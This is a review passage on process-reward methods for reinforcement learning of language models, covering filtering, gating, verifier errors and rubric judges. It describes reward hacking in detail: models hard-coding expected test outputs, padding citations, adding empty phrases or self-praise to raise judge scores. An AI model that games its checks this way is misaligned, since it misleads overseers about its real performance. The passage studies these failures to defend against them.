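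Suppose the model writes eight responses and the filter keeps four. Five of the eight are correct, with average step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and three are wrong, with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The filter keeps the correct responses that scored 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones that scored 0.4 and 0.2. GRPO then gives the two correct responses an advantage of 1 and the two wrong ones −1. The correct response with poor steps (0.3) has no effect on training, whereas a correctness gate could have given it a negative advantage. The filter also drops the wrong response with good steps (0.7), so training doesn't penalize its mostly sound reasoning.

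(The paper's algorithm, read literally, treats wrong answers the other way round. It multiplies their averages by −1 and then keeps the lowest results, which would be the wrong answers with the best steps. The abstract describes the rule given here, so this is probably a slip in the notation.)

PROF ranks correct and wrong responses separately because their process scores are distributed differently. With a single ranking, the filter could discard most of one kind, leaving GRPO few to compare with the other. Keeping equal numbers of correct and wrong responses also maximizes the variance of the outcome rewards. But if every response is wrong, the kept ones all have the same reward and the model learns nothing, as with a correctness gate.

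To test how well the filter finds bad reasoning, Ye and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, judge responses from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. In one example, a solution to a counterfeit-coin puzzle starts by weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, which can't balance, but still gets the right number of weighings.

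Discarding the half of the correct responses with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, a modest improvement over the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would have removed. The filter lowered the flawed share from 26% to about 18%, but also discarded about 44% of the sound responses.

### PROF against a plain mixture

Ye and colleagues mainly compare PROF with a weighted sum they call Blend, which averages the PRM's step scores, multiplies the average by 0.8 and adds it to the outcome reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and also tested Llama models. In the conference abstract, they report that PROF's final accuracy is over 4% higher than that of such blending approaches. In the full paper, they also report an advantage of almost 2% over baselines matched for compute and group size. The second comparison matters because PROF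 samples more responses than it trains on, and extra samples alone raise the chance of getting a correct answer to a hard problem.

These results favor the filter, but they don't show that agreement between the two scores explains the gain. The outcome reward in the paper is 1 or −1. If Blend uses the same scale and the PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most −0.2, so Blend never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. Part of its weakness would then come from groups where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, because GRPO magnifies small differences in the PRM's scores there. PROF gets no signal from these groups, and a correctness gate or a simple rule that skips them might bring some of the same benefit.

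Each test score averages 16 responses per problem, which reduces the noise from testing but not the variation between training runs. There seems to be no independent replication.

### A score that estimates the chance of success

The Conditional Reward Model (CRM) takes a different approach and builds the link to the outcome into the score itself. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate h(t), the probability that step t makes the first fatal error, given that all earlier steps were sound. The estimated probability that a response with T steps reaches the right answer is then

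$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1 - h(t)\big)$$

and step t earns the reward log(1 − h(t)). If three steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. The steps earn −0.105, −0.105 and −0.693, which add up to −0.904, the logarithm of 0.405.

No step can earn more than 0, so padding never increases the total. Ten extra steps with an error probability of 0.01 each would lower it by about 0.1. Gao and colleagues' Clip has the same property, but CRM's total is also an estimate of the log-probability of a correct answer.

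The model is trained on solutions labelled with whether the final answer is correct and, if it isn't, where the first error occurs. It learns to raise S(T) for correct solutions and lower it for wrong ones, while also learning to identify the labelled step as the first error.

Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential. Shaping normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee doesn't hold here because they don't set the potential of a finished response to 0, so the total still differs between responses. This is necessary in runs without a verifier, where the rewards would otherwise all cancel and leave nothing to learn from.

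### Training without a verifier

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems, with four responses per prompt. They used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. PQM is a reward model that learns to rank steps. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Without a verifier | With a verifier |
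|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PQM | 36.6% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM and PQM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The responses became long and repetitive, and one ended by repeating "Let's solve the first 9 terms" line after line. CRM did not collapse this way, and without a verifier it scored higher than the verifier alone.

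CRM still depends on ground truth when used without a verifier, because it learned from labelled solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems before the training run began. The developer only avoids needing answers to the new problems. CRM's lead over the verifier also rests partly on AIME 2024, where the model trained with CRM solved 13 of 30 problems and the model trained with the verifier alone solved 9. The model trained with both solved 10, which suggests that the benchmark is noisy. Without AIME 2024, CRM's lead falls from 4.9 to 3.2 points. There seems to have been only one run per reward.

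Two ablations suggest that CRM's stability depends on both the logarithm and the way it learns its probabilities. Using 1 − h(t) as the reward, instead of its logarithm, led to reward hacking and an average of 36.8%. Taking the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores also failed, at 35.3%, even though those rewards can't be positive either. This is probably because an ordinary PRM can mark every step after an error as wrong, so the logarithm penalises the same error repeatedly and encourages the model to stop early. Responses did become much shorter in these runs.

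The figures call for some caution because the two failed versions have identical scores on four of the six benchmarks. Either both results come from checkpoints that had hardly changed, or the table contains a mistake.

### Trusting the reward that changes the model least

The methods described so far assume that the developer knows which reward to trust. In Trust-Anchored Gating, Li and colleagues instead choose the controlling reward through anchor election. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward, then pick the reward whose copy drifts least from the original model.

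Their drift measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged per token. It measures how much more probable the copy's own responses are under the copy than under the original model. Forward KL uses the original model's responses instead, and measures how much more probable they are under the original than under the copy.

The direction of the KL divergence matters because reward hacking often makes a very rare behavior common. Suppose the copy gives a strange response 5% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original. Forward KL gives that response almost no weight because the original almost never writes it, so forward KL stays at about 0.05 however rare the response is in the original. Reverse KL is about 0.5 if the original wrote the response once in a million attempts, and about 1.2 if once in a trillion.

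The table gives both measures for the mathematics experiments, each estimated on 256 held-out prompts. In every pair, the first number is for the auxiliary reward and the second for correctness.

| Model, auxiliary reward | Reverse KL | Ratio | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 3.47, 0.29 | 12.0 | 0.16, 0.16 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 4.25, 0.18 | 23.4 | 0.36, 0.13 |
| 4B, brevity | 4.18, 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.15, 0.68 |
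| 4B, negative answers | 1.46, 0.52 | 2.8 | 0.60, 0.42 |

Measured by reverse KL, the auxiliary reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, and 12 to 21 times as far in the programming experiments. Choosing the reward with the smaller shift therefore meant choosing correctness every time, but it would have meant choosing brevity on the 4B model if the shift had been measured by forward KL.

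The smallest of these gaps is a ratio of 2.8, which leaves only a modest margin if the drift measurement itself can vary by a factor of almost two. The correctness reward was apparently the same in both settings for each model, yet its drift was 0.29 in one and 0.18 in the other on the 1.7B model, and 1.01 and 0.52 on the 4B model.

The brevity results also depend on averaging drift per token. If the brevity copy writes nine tokens per response and the correctness copy writes about 300, the smaller model's total drift per response is about 31 for brevity and 87 for correctness, so brevity would win an election based on total drift. Li and colleagues reasonably divide by length to make the copies comparable, but this tends to make a reward that shortens responses look less trustworthy.

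The three-action model also shows that a bad reward can easily win by reinforcing something the original model already does often. A copy that has learned to always take one action has a drift of −log p, where p is how often the original took that action. If the original solves a problem 7% of the time, learning to always solve it gives a drift of about 2.7. If the original already writes in a confident tone half the time, learning to always do so gives a drift of only about 0.7.

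Li and colleagues caution that low drift doesn't prove agreement with the true goal. They also note that the method assumes at least one of the rewards has no rare shortcut. They tested it on exact checks for correctness, length, sign and speed, but not on a learned process score.

### Agreement can be lost, or measured badly

All of these tests assume that a score that agrees with outcomes when the developer checks it will also be safe to train on. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. In addition to training with the reward models, they used them to pick the best of 32 finished solutions to each MATH-500 problem. With 3-billion-parameter scorers, the ordinary PRM and CRM picked a correct solution almost equally often, 55.2% and 56.6% of the time. When the two were used as training rewards, the results were nearly 12 points apart, and the PRM's run collapsed. The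 scorers in the two tests may have differed in size, but the contrast is still large.

One explanation is that training changes the responses being scored. Fan and colleagues trained their scorer on responses from an ordinary GRPO run, so none came from a model that the scorer had been rewarding. CRM's labels also predate its training run, and anchor election tests each reward in a run that is shorter than the main one and uses much smaller batches. A short test would miss an exploit that appears late. In the PURE experiments, for example, the model trained normally for 270 steps before it began answering "Thank you."

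The trust weight and PROF are better in this respect because they compare the scores again in every group. But they can only detect a score that favors wrong answers. Suppose a stock phrase adds 0.3 to the process score, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contain it. Both averages rise by 0.15, so the gap between them and γ stay the same. Among both right and wrong answers, the responses with the phrase get a higher reward, so training makes the phrase more common. PROF would also tend to keep the correct answers that contain the phrase, so it would spread even though the process score isn't part of PROF's reward.

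The comparison is also noisy in a small group. Suppose right answers really do score 0.1 higher on average, and the scores of each kind have a standard deviation of 0.2. With four right and four wrong answers, the measured gap has a standard error of

$$0.2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 0.14$$

If the errors are roughly normal, the wrong answers will have the higher average score in about 24% of such groups, and a useful score will lose some of its weight there. With one right answer and seven wrong ones, this rises to about 32%.

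The opposite error, giving weight to a worthless score, is more serious. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the right answers will still score higher in half the groups, and γ will be 1 there. In the other groups the gap is usually small, so γ falls only slightly. With four right and four wrong answers, a worthless score would keep about 95% of its weight on average.

Averaging the gap over 100 groups would cut the standard error to about 0.014 and make a worthless score much easier to recognise. A rule that also lowered the weight when the gap was close to zero could then reduce that score's influence. However, a pooled average could hide a type of problem on which the score is consistently wrong, and Fan and colleagues chose to weight each question separately to catch those cases.

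## When the correctness check that controls the gate is wrong

The trust weight and PROF test a process score by comparing it with the verifier's result, so both depend on the verifier being right. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, a correctly low process score for that answer looks less reliable. A correctness gate depends on the verifier even more directly, because a wrong answer that passes the check receives the process reward as well as the outcome reward.

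Correctness checks often accept wrong answers in programming, where a program can pass every available test and still be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) cites an audit which found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect patch.

### A fake solution against honest attempts

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a task that asks for a function to sort a list, and the verifier runs three tests, one of them on an empty list. One response stores the three expected outputs and returns them. Another sorts correctly but is clumsily written. The other six sort ordinary lists but crash on an empty one. The table uses Trust-Anchored Gating with λ = 1 and a judge that scores the hard-coded response higher because of its neat comments.

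| Response | Tests | Process score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs | pass | 1 | 1 | 2.10 |
| Clumsy but correct | pass | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.30 |
| Six honest attempts | fail | 0.9 | 0 | −0.57 |

With the outcome reward alone, the first two responses would each have an advantage of 1.73. The gate makes things worse here because it gives the fake solution a larger advantage than the real one. The six honest attempts get no credit for their high process scores.

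A better judge would help only partly. Even if it gave the fake solution a process score of 0, the gate's floor would still give that solution a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of 1.32. A pure product would lower the reward to 0 and the advantage to −0.38. This supports using a low floor, despite the risk to valid but unusual solutions.

### When accepted errors outgrow correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training favors wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which they call hacks, over correct answers. They assume a fixed verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0 and never rejects a correct answer. They also replace random sampling with the exact average update and include no process reward.

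Let G be the correct responses, H the hacks and N the rejected responses. The acceptance rate p is the probability that a response passes, and the hacked share q is the fraction of passing responses that are hacks. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction of change in the model that raises this probability fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

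$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, measures whether the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. It can be positive or negative. The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses.

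The simplest case is a model with one possible response of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each. The logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers then changes at the rate

$$(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the hack and the correct answer. If the model hacks 20% of the time and solves the problem 10% of the time, the hack pulls ahead although both responses earn the same reward. As in the three-action model, the more common response gains faster.

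A growing hacked share doesn't always mean that the model is getting worse. Correct answers can still become more common if acceptance rises quickly enough. Their probability is p(1 − q), so it falls only when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mark rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

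### Why equal error rates can end differently

The error rate affects the growth condition only through q. The rest of the condition depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts and how easily the model can learn to produce them.

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at random. Accepted and rejected wrong answers then look alike on average, so s_H equals s_N and the left side of the condition becomes

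$$-(1-q)\,\lVert s_G - s_N\rVert^2$$

This can't be positive, so the hacked share never grows. A second verifier with the same initial error rate might wrongly accept only programs that store the expected outputs. Storing outputs is a consistent pattern that the model can learn separately from solving the problem, so the hacked share can grow.

Moya and colleagues show something similar in a small simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. All three versions below start with an acceptance rate of two-thirds and a hacked share of 0.3.

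| Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Sum | Correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | rise briefly, then fall |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | rise, then fall |
| −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rise throughout |

The simulation changes the features of the rejected responses but not the verifier, so it doesn't directly compare two verifiers. But changing which errors a verifier accepts also changes the groups H and N, and the same formula applies. Arunkumar and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Egashira and colleagues, who built systematic errors into a verifier for arithmetic. The results ranged from slower learning to collapse, and the overall error rate didn't predict which would happen.

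The outcome also depends on the starting share, q. With leakage at −1, correct answers rose throughout the simulation when q started at 0.1 and fell throughout when it started at 0.5. Each result is an average over ten random draws of the features.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The model first learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were hacks and 40% were answers the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, averaged over five seeds.

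This result shows that GRPO can almost eliminate correct answers while the reward approaches its maximum. It provides little evidence about how often that happens in practice, because the researchers supplied the shortcut in every prompt and had already taught the model to use it. The paper dates from September 2026, so it probably hasn't been independently replicated yet.

### Why the training log can't reveal the problem

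Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's record alone can't guarantee that a developer will notice accepted errors during training. Two training runs with the same verifier could receive the same rewards even if every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The model would then get the same updates and the logs would be identical, so an alarm that relies only on those logs would go off equally often in both runs.

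A similar argument shows that no update is guaranteed to fix the hacking. Suppose the check accepts the same responses in two cases, but the correct responses in one case are the hacks in the other. Any update that reduces hacks in the first case then reduces correct answers in the second. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't provide a guarantee either, because the penalty depends on how far the model moves, not on whether its answers are right.

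The proof covers only methods that have no outside information about correctness. A judge that reads the solution may have such information, which is one reason to keep a process score inside the gate. For this reason to hold, the judge must detect errors that the verifier misses, and its agreement with the verifier is not evidence that it can.

Moya and colleagues instead check a sample of accepted responses against the true answer. They estimate which change would make the detected hacks less likely, remove the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and add the rest to the normal update. In the digit task, accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a random quarter. The task has one dominant hack, so even a small sample catches it often. Rarer and more varied errors would probably need more checking.

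### Seven damaged verifiers

Researchers usually don't know how accurate a verifier is. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a task in which a program can compute the true score of an explanation. In their task, an authorization policy allows or blocks a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and login status, with only 124,416 possible combinations.

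The program can therefore find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision, meaning a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are and contains none that are unnecessary. The model gets the request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. The explanation's true score is an F1 score that combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers). The score is lower if the explanation is too long or misstates the decision.

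Each run trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with groups of eight and tested it on 96 requests under policies it hadn't seen. The model scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. Two runs with the exact score as the reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871. The other runs used a verifier with one damaged part, while the exact program kept recording the true score. The loss is the difference between that true score and 0.871. Where two numbers are given, they come from two separate runs.

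| Damaged verifier | What it does | Loss in true score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | checks only the word "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.158 | almost no learning signal |
| Sufficiency | checks whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.204, 0.232 | exploited |
| Recall-only | ignores irrelevant citations | 0.179 | exploited |
| Extraction noise, 5% | misreads each feature as cited or uncited 5% of the time | 0.051 | slightly weaker learning |
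| Extraction noise, 15% | the same, 15% of the time | 0.193, 0.223 | much weaker learning |
| Extraction noise, 30% | the same, 30% of the time | 0.230 | much weaker learning |
| Coarse categories | confuses related features | 0.027, 0.065 | mostly harmless |
| Stale policy | uses a policy with one rule missing | −0.003, 0.031 | harmless |
| Judge model | a Claude Haiku model identifies the citations | 0.006 | harmless |

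The two exact runs differ by 0.067, so the smallest losses mean little. The larger losses are clearer, although several come from a single run.

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations with extra citations. Adding features can never make a cited set less sufficient, and neither verifier penalizes irrelevant ones. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, only three of which mattered, so its precision was 3/8. The damaged verifier gave it 1.00, but its true score was 0.55. Explanations became slightly shorter during training, so a length limit wouldn't have caught the padding.

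The outcome-only verifier failed for a different reason. Almost every response stated the decision correctly, so 137 of the 150 steps had groups with equal rewards and gave no training signal.

None of these runs used a correctness gate, and most of the damage was to a process score, so applying the results to gates takes some inference. In this task, a gate that checked the decision would have been open for nearly every response. The damaged process score would have determined almost all the advantages, and the model could still have padded its citations.

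### Are generous verifiers worse than noisy ones?

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half an error. They also recorded whether its scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). The stale policy's scores were far too low but rarely changed which explanation ranked higher. This is probably why it did no harm, since GRPO only compares responses within a group.

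They conclude that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error, after adjusting for the share of steps that had a learning signal. In the original runs, before this adjustment, the exploited sufficiency verifier and the verifier with 15% noise were about equally harmful. Their selection errors were 0.209 and 0.192, and their average losses were 0.218 and 0.208.

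The difference was clearer when the researchers repeated the experiments with different software. With the same type of LoRA adapter, sufficiency lowered performance by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, while 15% noise lowered it by 0.018 and 0.012. Recall-only lowered it by 0.122. The advice to prefer a strict check over a generous one is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one family of tasks. It also doesn't show that a gate should be strict, because a strict gate can reject correct answers. The paper cites work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on GSM8K in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones.

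Arunkumar and colleagues report that the size of their original sufficiency loss did not replicate. Ten further runs, on Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, all showed some loss, and seven of the losses exceeded two standard errors. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, less than half the original average of 0.218. Adapter size, numerical precision and longer training didn't explain the difference. A model with 8 billion parameters didn't fit in memory, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds at larger sizes.

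Results with noise also depended on the optimiser. In an earlier version of the training code, which didn't limit the size of updates, the run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083, and one run with the exact reward fell to 0.401.

Training on nine real policies was inconclusive. The untrained model already scored 0.759 on five others, and even with the exact reward, 85 of 150 steps had no learning signal. None of the losses could be distinguished from zero. In a separate test on the same five policies, the model that had learned to pad on artificial policies got the highest F1 score, 0.779, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. It cited nearly every relevant feature but also many irrelevant ones, and its F1 score did not reveal this padding, although F1 had done so in the artificial task.

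### Using the majority answer as the label

Some gates have no ground truth at all. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* builds on test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which samples several answers to a problem and treats the most common one as correct. A response that agrees with the majority earns 1 and any other earns −1. The paper adds a bonus for responses in the majority:

$$R_i = 2g_i - 1 + 0.1\,b_i$$

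Here g is 1 if the response agrees with the majority and 0 if it doesn't. The term b is zero outside the majority. Within the majority, b compares the response's auxiliary score with the group's average and lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so it changes the reward by at most 0.05.

The auxiliary score comes from the model's own token probabilities. One version measures confidence, and the other favors responses whose uncertainty changes smoothly from one part to the next but varies over the response as a whole.

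Suppose five of eight responses to the pens problem give 9 and three give the correct answer, 10. The five wrong responses open the gate and earn about 1, while the three correct ones earn −1. GRPO gives them advantages of about 0.77 and −1.29, so training makes 9 more common and more likely to win the next vote on this problem. If all eight responses agree on 9, only the auxiliary score distinguishes them, and a confidence score would favor the most confident wrong response.

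A wrong label does less harm when the answers are scattered. If two responses share a wrong answer, five each give a different wrong answer and one is correct, the shared answer wins the vote and becomes the label. Training then rewards two wrong responses and penalises the correct one, but it also correctly penalises the other five.

The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters for two epochs on 30 problems from AIME 2026, without using the reference answers. The table shows average accuracy over AIME 2026 and three other benchmarks.

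| | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.9% | 38.6% |
| Majority label only | 25.5% | 39.6% |
| With a random score | 26.0% | – |
| With the confidence score | 27.5% | 37.8% |
| With the uncertainty score | 27.6% | 39.6% |

On the smaller model, the uncertainty score beat the majority label alone by 2.08 points, but the paper's own uncertainty analysis estimates the gain at only 1.22 points (95% interval −0.25 to 2.85). On the larger model there was no gain. The intervals account for variation between questions but not between training runs.

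The majority answer must have been wrong fairly often. In a test without training, the smaller model's majority vote was right on only 25.9% of 300 questions, which included the AIME 2026 problems. Yet training on majority labels didn't lower accuracy on the AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 30.7% on the smaller model, a difference of one response in 150, and from 55.3% to 60.0% on the larger one. Two epochs on 30 problems may be too little training for errors to build up. The paper warns that a majority can share a misconception.

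Its clearest result comes from a setting with known answers. Training the smaller model to imitate correct solutions, with more weight on those with a high uncertainty score, beat equal weighting by 1.93 points (interval 0.44 to 3.44). The method involves no reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that the auxiliary score is more useful when the gate checks real correctness.

### Right answers found by guessing

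A verifier can also accept a correct answer that the model reached by trial and error. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking, which they define as reaching the right final answer through a shortcut that replaces the reasoning step the problem is meant to test. The model might guess a formula from a few cases, or recall a likely answer and check only that it fits some of the conditions. This is broader than the Miracle Steps described earlier because it includes shortcuts that are plainly visible.

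Solution hacking was found in 2.2% of solutions for common problems, 28.3% for Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Among answers marked correct, the rate ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across leading models.

The definition leaves room for disagreement. In one example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, about 200,162, and tests nearby numbers until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack, but a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer is right. Whether the solution deserves credit depends on what the problem was supposed to test.

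To check their automatic judge, Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The experts flagged 35.2% as hacked and the judge flagged 32.4%. The judge found only 61% of the hacks the experts identified, so Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. The rates may not be lower bounds, however, because the judge also flagged about 17% of the clean solutions, as calculated from the published figures. With error rates like these, the judge would overestimate the rate of hacking wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were really hacked.

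A test in which the model was told not to take shortcuts gives some independent support. The model's accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, as it declined to answer 27.3% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts, according to the judge, fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

These rates describe finished models on benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with a correctness gate could plausibly make guessing more common, but this is a conjecture. On a hard problem, a lucky guess may be the only accepted response in its group, and it would get the largest possible advantage. The process score could discourage guessing when the group also contains a proper derivation. However, Ren and colleagues point out that each step of a guessed solution can be valid, as when a model correctly tests one candidate after another. A PRM that looks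 for errors step by step could therefore give a guessed answer a high score.

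## Gaming the process score among accepted answers

Even if the verifier makes no mistakes and every answer that passes the correctness gate is right, the model still gets a higher reward when the judge gives its solution a higher score. The model can sometimes raise that score without reasoning any better.

For example, a judge might give a higher score to solutions that end with "I have checked every step." In a group of eight answers, two are wrong and six are correct, with equally good reasoning. Five of the correct ones get a process score of 0.6, and the sixth gets 0.9 because it adds that sentence. Under Trust-Anchored Gating with λ = 1, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.95, which give advantages of 0.50 and 0.92, so the empty sentence nearly doubles the reinforcement. If all eight answers were correct, the one with the sentence would get an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65 and the other seven would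 get −0.38 each, because normalisation would amplify the differences in process score.

This kind of hacking mainly harms what the verifier can't check, such as the soundness or length of a solution. It can also lower accuracy, as it did in HaPRL's experiment with mismatched human traces. Most of the direct evidence on how models exploit judges comes from experiments in which a judge supplied the whole reward, so we can only infer how quickly the same would happen behind a gate.

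### One training judge and three outside judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on open-ended medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge model marked as met, with no outcome reward. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses with the same rubrics.

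At checkpoints 25 steps apart, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the weighted share that all three outside judges rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Rejected at the start | Rejected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | |
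| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% throughout | |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the outside judges' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving. In medicine, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model did.

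The rejected share could also rise for a harmless reason. Once a model meets most of the criteria it can meet, judge errors will account for more of the new credit. The stagnant outside scores and the decline on HealthBench are therefore better evidence of hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the judge treated a partly met requirement as fully met. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

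These errors could easily occur with a process rubric. In the pens problem, a criterion might require the model to multiply the number of boxes by the number of pens in each and then subtract the two that Ana gave away. A judge that accepts part of a requirement would mark the criterion as met after the multiplication alone. A correctness gate doesn't correct such errors when the final answer is right, so this finding should also hold for a gated mixture. The growth rates may differ, though, because correctness usually determines most of the advantage in groups with both right and wrong answers.

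### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse responses. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three outside models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows how their ratings without the rubric changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

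| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Training raised the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria that check for errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubric's imbalance and these results as a correlation, since they didn't train on a rebalanced rubric.

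Their study used one training run per setting, and every judge was a language model. With gating, a verifier would catch factual errors that changed the final answer, but it would miss a false aside in an otherwise correct solution and wouldn't check length. The loss of conciseness therefore seems more likely to carry over to gated training than the loss of factual correctness.

### Planting a bias in the judge

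A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on the reward

$$R = J + 0.5\,b$$

where J is the score from an ordinary rubric judge, and b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature and 0 if it doesn't. This is a weighted sum, so even a poor response can earn the bonus.

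The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the response itself, and a fixed layout. The researchers tested each one on instruction following and on medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessing phrases in instruction following and the fixed layout in medical questions, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features in those settings.

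The table gives the step at which hacking began, which is when the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good responses and in the rest during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good responses. The last column gives the estimate from an automatic detector.

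| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The model was slowest to exploit self-praise, which was much less common in good responses than in poor ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task also reinforces any features that tend to appear in good responses. The pattern is plausible but comes from only six runs, apparently one per setting.

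It also suggests which biases a model could still exploit under a correctness gate. The gate would remove most of the bonus for features that mainly accompany wrong answers, but less of the bonus for features common in correct ones, which are the features the model found fastest. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues didn't test a gate.

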